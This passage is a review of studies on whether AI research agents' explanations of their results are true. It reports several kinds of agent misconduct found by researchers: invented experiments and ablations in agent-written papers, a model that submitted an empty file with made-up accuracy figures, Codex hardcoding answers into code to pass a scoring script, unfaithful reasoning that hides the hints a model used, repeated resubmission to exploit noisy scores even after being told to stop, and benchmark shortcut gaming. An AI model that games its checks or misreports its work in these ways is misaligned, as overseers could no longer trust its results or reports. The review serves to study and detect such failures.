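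Exchanging reasons helped some of the researchers in *TASTE*. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's choices with those of two others who hadn't taken part in the same discussion, so agreement couldn't come from one partner giving way to the other. Among strongly confident researchers, agreement rose from 59% before discussion to 68% afterwards. Among all researchers, it fell from 53% to 49%. Discussion seems to have been useful mainly in combination with confidence ratings, although the 68% comes from only 65 comparisons. It may have helped partly because some researchers had misread a proposal and their partners pointed this out.

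People can also come up with the opposing explanation themselves. In *Effects of Explanation and Counterexplanation on the Development and Use of Social Theories* (1986), Anderson and Sechler found that people who had explained one relationship became less biased towards it after explaining how the opposite could be true. Someone assessing the school's gain could likewise write down how format practice might have produced all 8 points, then look for evidence that would distinguish this explanation from the school's.

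## Experiments on AI systems that explain their own results

AI systems now run experiments and write up the results, so they often supply the explanations that people and other models have to judge. Researchers can check whether these explanations are true by giving the systems problems whose answers the researchers already know.

### Telling muons from electrons

In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) gave AI agents a problem from particle physics. Some observatories detect particles with light sensors buried in ice. A fast charged particle gives off a faint glow called Cherenkov light, and a sensor records when each photon arrives. The agents had a simulation of a single sensor and had to find out whether arrival times could be used to tell a muon from an electron.

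A muon travels in a straight line and emits light at a fixed angle, so only light from a short stretch of its path reaches the sensor directly. Those photons arrive within a few nanoseconds (billionths of a second), and a few more arrive later. An electron sets off a compact shower of particles, whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds. Measuring the fraction of photons that arrive within a nanosecond of the first is one good way to tell the two apart. When the particles passed 10 metres from the sensor, this fraction was about 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons.

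An agent might instead measure the spread of the arrival times by their standard deviation. Stragglers make this larger for muons at 20 and 25 metres, but at 10 metres it is about the same for both particles. The agent could therefore find a real difference at 20 metres and wrongly explain it as one that holds at every distance.

Claude Opus 4.6 attempted the problem 20 times, five times with each of four prompts:

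- Open-ended: the research question and instructions for the simulation, with no hint about what to measure.
- Structured: the same question, three fixed distances and five compulsory steps, one of which was to write down what could be wrong.
- Fully specified: the formula for the early fraction and the physics behind it.
- Misleading: background that included a partly correct claim (muons have the larger spread) and a false one (electrons have the larger early fraction).

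Eulig also ran each prompt once with Gemini 2.5 Flash and once with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

An episode counted as a correct answer with a wrong mechanism if the agent's result held up but its explanation didn't. The result held up if the agent's method, reapplied to its own data at the distances it had cited, gave the same answer. The explanation failed if it contradicted those data, or if the agent presented it as general after testing only one or two distances. Agents that offered no explanation couldn't fail in this way.

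| Prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini models |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Structured | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Fully specified | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Misleading | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |
| All | 4 of 20 | 3 of 8 |

The agents made the same mistake in all three open-ended cases. Each measured the fraction of photons that arrived in the first 20% or 25% of the event's duration, rather than in the first nanosecond. The muon produces the sharper burst of early light, but at 10 metres this fraction was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, so the agents concluded that the electron's compact shower produced a sharper one. The electron's fraction was higher because electron events contained about eight times as many photons and were therefore more likely to include a very late one, which made the event longer. If most photons arrive within 10 nanoseconds and one arrives after 100, nearly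 all of them fall in the first quarter. At 25 metres, where both particles produced only about four photons, the difference disappeared.

These three cases depend partly on interpretation. One agent wrote that electrons have "a higher early fraction than muons", which is true of the fraction it had measured. Eulig read such statements as claims about the underlying physics, and on that reading they are false. The agents had also admitted that the measure worked less well at longer distances. They were honest about where the method works, but that doesn't make their explanation of why it works more accurate.

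An agent that has just corrected someone else's mistake may not have checked its own explanation. All five Claude agents given the misleading prompt rejected its false claim about electrons because their data contradicted it. One of them then chose the spread as its preferred measure and said that geometry alone spread a muon's light over 10 to 15 nanoseconds. But at 10 metres, where this explanation implied the biggest difference between muons and electrons, its own table listed a spread of 6.73 nanoseconds for muons and 6.52 for electrons. The agent also dismissed the early fraction because it considered the direction of the difference unreliable, although muons had the higher early fraction at all three distances in its table.

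A Gemini agent made a similar mistake with the structured prompt. It argued that electrons would have the larger spread at every distance, which was true at 10 metres in its own data but false at 20 and 25.

Eulig's sample shows that such failures occur but gives no reliable estimate of how often. Even if the 20 Claude episodes were a random sample, four failures would be compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 6% to 44%. They weren't random, because Eulig designed the prompts to differ and used only one scientific problem. Eulig also classified all the episodes alone, after they had finished. The structured prompt seems to have helped Claude but not Gemini. However, in four of its five structured episodes Claude abandoned timing measures, three times for a simple photon count, so it had no explanation of the timing to get wrong.

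A measure with a wrong explanation might still work well for someone who needs a sensor for one known distance. The explanation matters more when people move the sensor, as it did when planners took a nutrition programme from Tamil Nadu to Bangladesh. Eulig therefore proposes testing an agent's stated rule at a distance the agent hasn't used as evidence.

### Correct predictions from wrong laws

Successful predictions on new data don't guarantee a correct mechanism either. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) tested this with Synthetic Universes, a set of simulated worlds with slightly altered laws of physics. In one, gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.3 instead of 2. In another, drag grows with speed to the power 1.6 instead of 1. An agent based on Claude Code received a table of observations with neutral variable names and had to state the law.

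Chauhan scored each law in two ways. A program used it to predict the rest of the same motion and a new motion from a different starting point. A separate check compared the law with the true one. In 20 trials in altered worlds, 8 answers passed the prediction test and 5 recovered the law. Chauhan's counts imply this breakdown:

| | Recovered the law | Missed the law |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the prediction test | 2 | 6 |
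| Failed the prediction test | 3 | 9 |

The nine that failed both tests include two answers that the scoring program couldn't read.

All five agents in the altered-drag world predicted well, but only one found the true law. Another agent's analysis suggested a power of about 1.54, close to the true 1.6, but the agent reported the familiar proportional law because it was simpler. The proportional law passed both prediction tests.

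A wrong law can pass a test that covers only some conditions. Suppose the true drag is v^1.6, where v is speed, and an agent proposes that it is simply v. At speeds between 0.9 and 1.1, the two laws differ by less than 7%, so either would pass a test limited to those speeds. At a speed of 3, the true drag is about 5.8, nearly twice what the agent's law predicts.

The gravity trials mostly showed the opposite pattern. Four of five agents recovered the law, but only one predicted well. Chauhan suggests that small errors in the other numbers may have built up over many orbits. For example, if an agent's law makes each orbit 0.5% too long, the predicted position will be a tenth of an orbit behind after 20 orbits. A failed prediction therefore doesn't always refute the mechanism behind it.

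Chauhan had attempted only 23 of 60 planned runs, and only two of the scored runs used worlds with ordinary laws, so the results can't show whether familiar physics misled the agents. Chauhan also hadn't finished checking whether the observations contained enough information to identify the altered laws, so some of the failures may be due to insufficient information. But a few clear examples are enough to show that an agent can predict accurately without finding the correct mechanism.

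### High scores without understanding

Agents can also reach a high score by trial and error. In *CausalGame*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 30 models to design drones that would survive simulated missions. Each agent could test up to 200 drones in at most ten batches, and then submitted a final design and a report explaining it. The researchers tested the final design on 1,000 drones.

In one group of scenarios, a working antenna helps the enemy detect a drone, so the drones that return tend to have damaged antennas. An agent that sees only these survivors may decide to strengthen the antenna, which can lower the survival rate. The best model averaged a survival rate of 68.0%, while the best possible designs achieved 78% to 85%, depending on the scenario.

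Three AI judges compared the reports with the true causes. Between 87% and 92% of sessions scored zero on each of the three criteria for causal reasoning. In the antenna scenarios, the average score for identifying the main cause rose from 0.05 for the least successful designs to 0.42 for the most successful, so success was some evidence of understanding. In the other group of scenarios, only two sessions reached the top level of survival, and both scored zero for causal reasoning.

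In 39 sessions, agents also declared success for designs that fell clearly short of the required survival rate. One agent, before seeing its final result of 50.1%, said it expected to exceed the 75% threshold.

*CausalGame* does contain evidence that a correct explanation can help identify a lasting gain. Among designs with survival rates of 75% to 85% in the small test batches, survival in the final test rose by an average of 3.0 points when the report met all three causal criteria and fell by 4.5 points when it didn't. Designs whose reports cited specific results, linked data to conclusions or admitted weaknesses had no such advantage. The comparison isn't an experiment on explanations, and few sessions did well on the causal criteria. The judges had also been given the true causes, which readers of a real research report don't have. Those readers can more easily check whether a report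 cites its data, but citing data didn't predict which gains would last.

An agent can give a correct explanation without having discovered it. In early runs, a label in the software leaked the name of the hidden scenario. One agent inferred from the name that conditions would change between the test batches and the final mission, although none of its data had shown this. In trials with the leak, access to the name raised survival by an average of 18.5 points. The researchers removed the leak before collecting their main results.

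### Experiments that nobody ran

A system that explains its results may also invent evidence for the explanation. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts with a published machine-learning paper and its code, changes the method until it beats the original score, and then writes a paper about the new version. When the new method did better, the writing agent sometimes gave plausible but groundless reasons for the improvement. The system had no procedure for finding out why a change had worked, so the agent was much like someone explaining a school's gain after seeing only the test scores.

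The papers also described side experiments that the system had never run, especially ablations, in which researchers remove one part of a method to see whether it matters. When an AI reviewer complained that a paper had too few ablations, the writing agent often invented some, and the review score went up. An invented ablation is more misleading than an unsupported explanation because it looks like evidence that a step of the mechanism matters. A reader would need the original experiment files to discover that the ablation was never run.

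Telling the agent not to invent results didn't fully stop it from doing so. Giving it detailed, well-organised records of the real experiments helped more, but it still invented some. In one set of papers, Miyai and colleagues found more false numbers and claims in those that an AI reviewer had scored 6.25 and 6.5 than in one it had scored 6.

Some of the system's score gains were false. One task was to distinguish images of known categories from images of unknown ones. The testing program supplied the two kinds in separate batches, and the agent wrote code that used each batch's statistics to adjust its calculations. Since every image in a batch was of the same kind, those statistics contained information that wouldn't be available if the images were mixed. Miyai and colleagues attribute the mistake to a lack of expertise in the field. They describe similar cases but don't report how often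 such mistakes occurred.

### What models write when they take a shortcut

If a score comes from a shortcut, an explanation can mislead by leaving the shortcut out. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested this on reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They added hints to questions, such as an answer hidden in the accompanying data, and looked for cases where a model switched to the hinted answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that, across six kinds of hint, models often mentioned the hint in fewer than 20% of the cases where they had used it. When the researchers trained models in settings where a shortcut earned rewards, the models learned to exploit it but seldom said so, and sometimes wrote justifications for wrong answers instead.

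A similar problem can occur in programming. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) studies models that must repair faulty code and earn a reward if it passes a set of visible tests. A model can pass by writing a lookup table of the expected answer to each test, while its reasoning describes a search for the fault. Anyone who read only the reasoning would think the higher score came from better repairs.

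In other experiments, models wrote openly about their shortcuts. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models released in 2024 and 2025 on practical computing tasks that offered opportunities to cheat. The models took shortcuts in 0% to 13.9% of cases. Models whose reasoning was visible gave an explicit rationale for the shortcut in 72% of the episodes where they took one.

In one episode, a DeepSeek model had to train a classifier and report its accuracy. The model read the code that would check its work and noticed that the checker only looked for a file and three numbers. It then submitted an empty file and invented plausible numbers. In its reasoning, it described this as prioritising a valid submission because time was short.

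The examples that Thaman quotes are mostly reasons for taking a shortcut, and they describe the shortcut fairly openly, so the 72% is not the share of gamed results that came with a false explanation. Someone who read the DeepSeek model's reasoning would learn that its accuracy figures were invented, which they would not learn from the submitted figures alone. Thaman also doesn't say in the main text what counted as a rationale, so the exact percentage is less informative than the examples.

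Differences in the tasks may explain why these results differ from those of Yanda Chen and colleagues. According to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models often reveal a shortcut in their reasoning when the shortcut takes several steps and a lot of exploration, but they frequently use a simple one without saying so. A model can copy a hinted answer without mentioning the hint, but it is harder to study a checker's code and work out how to satisfy it without writing some of that down.

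### Three explanations for every stock signal

Novy-Marx and Velikov (2025) show in *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship* how easily language models can now produce explanations. They formed 31,460 possible predictors of stock returns from company accounts, tested them against past returns and well-known predictors, and kept 96. For each one, a language model wrote three complete papers with different economic explanations of why it worked, making 288 in all. Another model gave the predictors suitable names. Some of the earlier research that the papers cited to support their arguments didn't exist.

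The published version, *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (2026), reports 95 predictors. In a later set of papers, Novy-Marx and Velikov had models write four versions of the paper for each predictor. One attributed the returns to investors being slow to absorb information, another to companies' production decisions and a third to people's consumption. In the fourth, the model was free to choose the explanation.

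If the three explanations for each predictor in the original set are mutually exclusive, at most one can be right, so at least 192 of the 288 papers give a wrong explanation. The number could be lower if several mechanisms contribute to the same return. The instructions called for an explanation of every predictor, whatever its true cause, so the existence of an explanation has a likelihood ratio of 1.

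The experiment measures how easily a model can supply explanations, not how often experts would find them convincing. It also doesn't show that the predictors are worthless. They passed strict statistical tests, and in the earlier comparison by Andrew Chen and colleagues, predictors found without theory kept about half their returns.

Novy-Marx and Velikov point out that researchers invented explanations after seeing their results even before language models. Reviewers and editors often ask for an "economic story", which encourages this. Writing one used to take time and specialised knowledge, which limited how many alternatives an author could try, but a model can write several in the time it takes a person to read one.

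### Honest error, rationalisation and deception

A false explanation can come from honest error, rationalisation or deception. Suppose a school credits reading aloud with a gain that came from format practice. It makes an honest error if it reached that conclusion from the evidence it had and reported its reasoning accurately. It rationalises if it chose the programme for another reason, such as the higher score, and then found an argument to defend the choice. Rationalisation can be sincere, because people don't always know what influenced them. The school deceives if it knows that format practice produced the gain but credits reading aloud so that others will believe it.

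For an AI system, researchers can use these terms to describe what produced an explanation and what information the system had, without assuming that it has human feelings or intentions. Each kind of experiment can detect some of these differences but not others:

| Experiment | What it can detect | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compare an explanation with the data or the true law | A false explanation | Whether it was an error, a rationalisation or a deception |
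| Add a hint and see whether the answer changes | An influence that the explanation leaves out | Whether the system was trying to hide it |
| Compare a paper with the experiment files | Invented evidence | Why the system invented it |
| Compare private reasoning with actions and reports | A false report that the system's reasoning shows to be invented | Shortcuts that the reasoning never mentions |

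Eulig's experiment is of the first type. Eulig describes the agents' explanations as faithful accounts of their reasoning, which would make them honest errors, but also says that nobody verified this. The agent that defended the spread of arrival times may have believed its geometric argument, or it may have settled on the spread first and then written a defence. Its final report would look the same in both cases. Chauhan and *CausalGame* also mainly test whether an answer is correct, although the drag case comes closer to revealing how the agent chose, because the agent's records show that it had evidence for another law and preferred the simpler one.

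The hint experiments provide better evidence of rationalisation, because the researchers control something that influences the answer. If adding a hint changes a model's answer and the model gives only other reasons, its explanation is incomplete at best. Researchers can also test an explanation by changing it. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes work by Lanham and colleagues, who inserted mistakes into a model's written reasoning and checked whether its answer changed. If the answer stays the same when the stated reasons no longer support it, those reasons probably didn't produce it. The paper reports that larger and more capable models seemed less faithful to their written reasoning in these tests.

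Invented experiments are harder to classify. The Jr. AI Scientist system kept inventing results after its developers had forbidden it, which might suggest deception. But it invented fewer when it had better records of the real experiments, so it may have been filling gaps with the kind of text a paper usually contains. Novy-Marx and Velikov requested the rationalisations in their papers, so the papers show that models can rationalise when asked, but not that they do so unprompted.

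The DeepSeek model's invented accuracy figures are the strongest evidence of deception among these cases. Its reasoning showed that the figures didn't come from any measurement, but it submitted them as results anyway. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes similar behaviour outside tests. In a study of real coding sessions, the research organisation Transluce found high rates of "overselling", or false claims that a task had succeeded.

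The difference also affects how far to trust the reported gain. An honest mistake about the mechanism is little reason to doubt a score that someone else measured, but invented evidence is a strong reason to doubt every other number from the same source until someone has checked the files.

Private reasoning is useful evidence only while models keep writing down what they are doing. Thaman notes that anyone who relied on the reasoning alone would miss the 28% of shortcuts that had no explicit rationale. That share could rise if developers penalise models for what they write. According to Rogero, models trained this way can learn to hide their shortcuts and keep using them.

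## Records of research agents that raised their scores

A research agent leaves code, logs and notes that people can compare with its score and its explanation of the gain. Several teams have published such records since April 2026. Most of these teams wanted the agents to find a better method, so their records reflect ordinary use more closely than experiments with altered physics or planted hints do.

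### Memorised answers in a verse detector

In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write part of an app that helps people memorise the Quran. The program received an automatic transcript of a recording and had to identify which verses someone had recited and divide the words between those verses, or reject the recording if it wasn't a recitation. The score was the sum of three error rates, so lower was better. A program that rejected everything scored 2.

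Two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each started from the same blank file three times. They changed the program, ran the scoring script, kept the change if the score improved, and repeated this for up to an hour or 30 attempts. Claude Code's final programs scored 0.078 on average and Codex's scored 0.007, about ten times better (lower is better).

All six programs used the same general method. They standardised the spelling, used short runs of words to find the right chapter, and aligned the transcript with the text. This would have been a true explanation of Codex's score, but it doesn't explain Codex's lead over Claude. After 13 attempts, about when Claude stopped, Codex was only modestly ahead, at 0.026 to 0.044 against Claude's 0.062 to 0.088. Codex then wrote special cases for individual recordings. Its final programs contained 19 to 41 verse numbers typed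 directly into the code, and Claude's contained none. A few may have been legitimate, because the count includes constants such as chapter boundaries. The instructions didn't forbid special cases, there was no held-out test, and the scoring script printed the right answer whenever a program got a recording wrong.

Inspecting the code showed that part of Codex's lead was gamed, so Askarbekuly and colleagues expected its work to do badly on new recordings. They then redesigned the experiment, holding out 107 of the 258 recordings as a test and telling both agents about it. They also removed the answers from the failure reports and isolated each run from the others. The agents started again from a blank file, and this time Codex memorised nothing.

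| Average error (lower is better) | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| First study, recordings used for optimising | 0.078 | 0.007 |
| Second study, recordings used for optimising | 0.069 | 0.020 |
| Second study, new recordings, finding and dividing verses | 0.121 | 0.085 |
| Second study, new recordings, full score | 0.121 | 0.251 |

Codex's general method did best on new recordings. Its full score was worse only because one of its three programs failed to reject a recording that wasn't a recitation. The test included two such recordings, so this mistake added 0.5 to that program's score. Codex's advantage was mainly consistency, since the best program from each agent scored about 0.08.

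The researchers had registered a narrower prediction, that Codex's score would worsen much more than Claude's between the old recordings and the new ones. Codex's score worsened by 0.231 and Claude's by 0.052. Without the one missed rejection, though, Codex's would have worsened by about 0.064, so the confirmed prediction is weak evidence about Codex's general method.

The memorised answers were thus good evidence that part of Codex's lead wasn't real, but a poor guide to the rest of its work. The second study can't show how the original programs would have done on new recordings, because the agents wrote new programs for it. It also changed four things at once, so nobody knows which change stopped the memorising.

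The best new program has replaced the app's hand-built one. On the held-out recordings, where lower scores are better, the old program scored 0.760 and the new one 0.079. This is nearly a tenfold improvement, but 0.5 of the old program's score came from one missed rejection. On finding and dividing verses, the score improved from 0.26 to 0.079, a little over threefold. The researchers also used the held-out results to choose the winner, so its score slightly overstates its performance.

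Some of what the agents reported was useful in its own right. Both said the same recording was probably mislabelled and declined to fit it. People checked the label and corrected it.

### Recovering 97% of a performance gap

In April 2026 Anthropic published a study of agents working on a research problem called weak-to-strong supervision. A strong AI model learns from the answers of a weaker one, and the aim is for the student to do better than its teacher. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success as

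gap recovered = (student's result − teacher's result) ÷ (best possible result − teacher's result)

where the best possible result is what the student achieves when it learns from correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% right and the best possible result is 80%, a student that gets 75% right has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a dataset of which of two chat replies people prefer, and recovered 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 within five more days.

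The agents couldn't see the test answers, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a score each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set part of the selection, so the 0.97 needed checking on other data. They tried two leading methods on new datasets, changing only the settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, about double the human result. The other recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made coding worse.

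The researchers attribute the failure in coding to the second method's heavy reliance on the student's guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code. They offered this explanation after seeing the result, but it has some independent support because they had measured the accuracy of those guesses separately. Anyone who wants to try the method elsewhere can also use the explanation by checking the student's guesses first.

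The team also tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, in Anthropic's own training system. The method had recovered 0.78 on the chat data, but here it gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method, while the technical report describes it as one of the top ones. It may also be the method that failed in coding, so these results can't be counted as independent tests of three methods.

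Some agents raised their scores by exploiting patterns in the datasets or weaknesses in the scoring system instead of finding better ways to learn from the teacher. None of the researchers had predicted these exploits. Anthropic detected and disqualified the entries that used them, and doesn't think the exploits invalidate the main result.

Some of the dataset shortcuts also worked on test data deliberately chosen to be different. In coding, for example, the researchers tested methods on harder problems from the same collection, which presumably contained the same patterns. The later tests on entirely different datasets are therefore better evidence for the best method than its original score is.

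The study also offers some evidence about whether plausible ideas work. During development, the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and many that sounded principled did not work. Progress was much slower than when agents received only a vague direction and could change course after early failures. Agents also succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. The study gives no counts, and the observations about the pool come from small preliminary runs, so readers cannot calculate how much a principled-sounding idea should raise expectations.

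### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

Even with a rising score and many reports, an outsider may struggle to tell how an agent's run went. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, an August 2026 account by the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, describes three runs by small groups of Claude agents. A run typically lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions. Each submission was scored on held-out data, and the agents could see the scores on a leaderboard.

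The researchers copied an agent's conversation partway through a run and asked the copy what its goal was and whether it would behave differently without competitors. A separate model then judged how closely the agent's stated goal and behaviour matched what the researchers wanted.

In the first run, the agents had to teach a model groups of linked attributes, such as a colour, an animal and a shape, so that it could fill in any that were missing. Scores climbed steadily, and the researcher, who knew the task well, reported that all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work. But one agent had concluded that the differences among its best results were mostly noise. It then submitted more than ten near-duplicates in a row, because only its best score would count. If the scores had errors like those of the 20 useless reading programmes, the best of ten identical entries would score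 about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average.

The team thought that this and other small instances of cheating hadn't damaged the run as a whole. But these instances show how a knowledgeable person can approve a run without noticing that part of the improvement came from repeated draws.

The second run produced the most useful research. The agents had to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive later training, and they reached the maximum score almost immediately. They then invented harder tests and eventually found a method that worked. A rerun with one fewer agent went much the same way. The team thinks the agents could pursue the purpose of the task because they had no score left to raise. This explanation is plausible, but the three runs also differed in subject and in how easy the results were to check, so it needs testing on other tasks.

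The third run went badly. The agents had to gather evidence and write a blog post defending a fixed conclusion, and AI judges graded the post. The same text could score 5.75 one time and 3.0 another. The agents noticed this and kept resubmitting the post in the hope of a lucky score. After about 150 submissions, it had barely changed. They went back to resubmitting even after the researchers told them to try something new. The team suspects that asking for a one-sided argument may have encouraged this. The researcher had written off a rerun, but the conversations with the agents revealed some real research in it, so the researcher's impression could be too harsh as well as too generous.

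The agents' reports also became harder to read as the runs went on. One late title from the second run includes the phrase "completes the keying x meta 2x2 to isolate meta's generalization contribution". A reader who can't follow an explanation can't judge whether it is plausible or test it. The researchers found that questioning the agents worked surprisingly well, but an agent could answer falsely, and a question about competition may prompt an answer about competition. A list of ten near-identical submissions is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on what the agent says about them.

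People can also pick a lucky result when they write up a run. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes agents that improved a search system, measured by how many of the relevant items appeared in its first six results. The headline figure was 1.82 times that of a hand-tuned baseline, but it came from the best of 11 evaluation dates, about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. On the average date, the figure would be about 1.6 times the baseline, so most of the gain remains. Here too, the agent never questioned whether the measure was the right one.

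### Gains that researchers checked further

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a larger Anthropic study, included more of the checking in the research itself. Its agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, trained small open models to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document.

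Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method and why it should work. The system locked the text before any results existed. Another AI model checked that the code matched the description. The score was the geometric mean of the results on three to five benchmarks, so a method that closed 80% of the gap to a perfect result on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero.

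Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the behaviour. For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not seen. The methods chosen for further testing usually did better than the untrained model in simulated conversations with an AI auditor, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Gains needed to be checked on other benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise a single benchmark for resisting hidden instructions, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. Of two other benchmarks for the same behaviour, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%).

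Even with several benchmarks, the highest scores may overstate the improvement. The auditor rated deception from 1 to 10, with lower ratings better. The untrained model received 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4 and the top method 5.7. For hidden instructions, the ratings were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The top method therefore did little or no better in the audits than the one from the middle of the leaderboard. The researchers tested only four methods for each of these two behaviours, and they note that the small models may have been close to the safest behaviour they could reach.

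The training that produced the gains may also have weakened the ability to follow precise instructions. Scores for that ability fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each fall was within the margin of error, so the methods passed the study's check on general ability, which could detect only drops of roughly 11 to 13 points or more. Still, falls in all ten cases would be unlikely if the training had no effect.

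The study also tested mechanisms that human experts had proposed. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety wrote 30 proposals covering seven of the behaviours, and other experts reviewed the proposals for technical soundness. For three of the seven behaviours, no proposal both passed the check on general ability and scored above zero. The researchers had published on the relevant problems and had up to eight hours for each idea, so their explanations were presumably careful. But they couldn't revise their methods after seeing results, whereas each winning agent method was the best of roughly 150. This makes the comparison unfair to the experts as researchers, but the results still show how often credible methods fail on their first test.

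The agents' explanations were locked in advance, but the study mostly tested whether their methods worked, not whether they worked for the stated reasons. An experiment on sycophancy came closer to testing the reasons by restricting what the agents could use. When they could use only ordinary training on example answers, the best method closed 4.5% of the gap. This rose to 18.7% when they could also train the model to stay close to a frozen copy of itself, and to 26.4% without restrictions. Each condition had only one run, but the comparison is evidence about which part of the method mattered, which a written explanation alone can't provide.

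### How often agents take a shortcut

In the study of ten behaviours, a separate AI monitor flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of the 39 were resubmissions of an unchanged method in the hope of a better score, and none became a method that the researchers reported. In *BAITBENCH*, by contrast, agents gamed the score in more than half of the runs.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents small prediction tasks with a planted shortcut. In one task, the same people or devices appeared in both the training set and the public test. The number to predict depended partly on measured features and partly on a fixed quirk of each person or device. A model that didn't use the shortcut could explain about 40% of the variation. An agent could instead average the same person's earlier results, which explained about 75% but was useless on a hidden test with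 new people.

Across 1,258 runs, two AI judges classed 57.1% of the submitted solutions as gaming on average. The rate was 82.5% for the task with repeated people or devices and 72.5% for a task with near-duplicate records. It was 16.3% when there was nothing to learn and the honest result was no better than guessing. Rates for individual agents ranged from 20.8% to 76.1%, although the agent with the lowest rate often recorded no experiments.

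An agent could correctly explain that the lookup works because records from the same person resemble one another, so earlier results help to predict later ones. But the lookup doesn't help to predict results for anyone new. In 42.7% of the runs that both judges classed as gaming, the agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy. In another 16.6%, it questioned whether the method was valid and submitted it anyway.

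A warning against such shortcuts lowered the rate of gaming only from 60.2% to 54.0%, but it had a larger effect on what agents wrote. Prasad and colleagues compared matched pairs of runs, one with the warning and one without, in which the agent gamed the score both times. With the warning, the share of explanations that presented the shortcut as a success fell from 55.5% to 36.6%, and the share that called it invalid rose from 9.7% to 26.5%. A reader who trusted a report because it did not present a shortcut as a success would therefore often have been wrong.

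The 57.1% rate comes from tasks that all contained an easy shortcut. If only a tenth of real tasks had one as tempting, and agents took it equally often, about 6% of results would be gamed this way. Nobody knows the real proportion. In pilot runs on an ordinary task, training a small language model, Prasad and colleagues saw no cheating, even when they pressured the agents.

The case reports can't supply the missing rate either. Codex memorised answers in all three runs, but even if those runs were a random sample, they would be compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 29% to 100%, and teams have more reason to publish surprising runs than dull ones. The figures also include only detected gaming. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could look compelling while containing systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, and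 detected cases can't show how common such errors are.

The rate of gaming can also change from one version of an agent to the next. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), agents rewrote the software that guided their own work, and a numerical grade determined which versions were kept. To test for gaming, the researchers had successive versions speed up small pieces of code, then put that code into real training programs to see how much of the gain remained. Later versions gamed the measurement less often, even though the grade had never measured gaming, and nobody knows which rewrite was responsible.

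## Tests that a false explanation would be likely to fail

Rates of gaming vary so much between tasks and between versions of an agent that they are a poor guide to whether any one gain is real. Someone judging a particular gain can test the accompanying explanation by using it to predict something that probably wouldn't happen if the explanation were false. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) calls for rigorous experimental tests because agents can produce compelling analyses more easily than anyone can verify them.

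Agents rarely run such tests. In *TruthInsightBench* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended scientific analysis, coding agents kept good records of how they reached their claims but scored only 11% to 16% on control testing, which includes trying simple baselines, data with no signal and competing explanations.

### Predicting the result in a new setting

Eulig proposed a "regime-shift" check after studying agents that wrongly explained how to tell muons from electrons. A reviewer turns the agent's explanation into a directional prediction, such as "muons will have the larger spread of arrival times", and tests it at a distance that the agent didn't use to form the explanation. If the prediction fails, a person examines the claim before anyone relies on it. The check requires at most one extra simulation, and in Eulig's episodes the data already existed.

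This check caught four of the seven bad explanations. The other three came from agents that had measured early light over a fraction of each event instead of over a fixed nanosecond. For those, Eulig used the agents' own data to recompute a measure already known to be sound, and got the opposite result. This second check takes one calculation but requires knowing a sound measure beforehand, so it suits replications better than discoveries.

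Eulig designed both checks after classifying the episodes, so catching all seven is weak evidence of how many new errors they would catch. The checks can also only refute an explanation, because a wrong one passes whenever it happens to predict the right direction. If the school in the reading example predicts that its programme will also raise scores in the next town, format practice will produce that result, because the programme uses the same worksheets there. The test needs a new setting where the rival explanation predicts a different result.

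### Blocking the claimed step

Researchers can also remove the step that supposedly produced the gain, keep everything else the same, and see whether the gain disappears. If it remains, that counts against the explanation. Eulig removed the latest 5% of photons from each event to test whether a muon's long track spreads out its light in time. If the track's geometry were responsible, this should have made little difference. At 10 metres the spread fell from 7.2 to 2.6 nanoseconds, so a small number of late photons had produced most of it.

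The school could replace reading aloud with an equal amount of silent reading in some randomly chosen classes. If those classes also gain 8 points, reading aloud probably wasn't the cause. But a gamed gain could pass this test if teachers practise question formats during the reading-aloud sessions, because replacing the sessions would also remove the practice.

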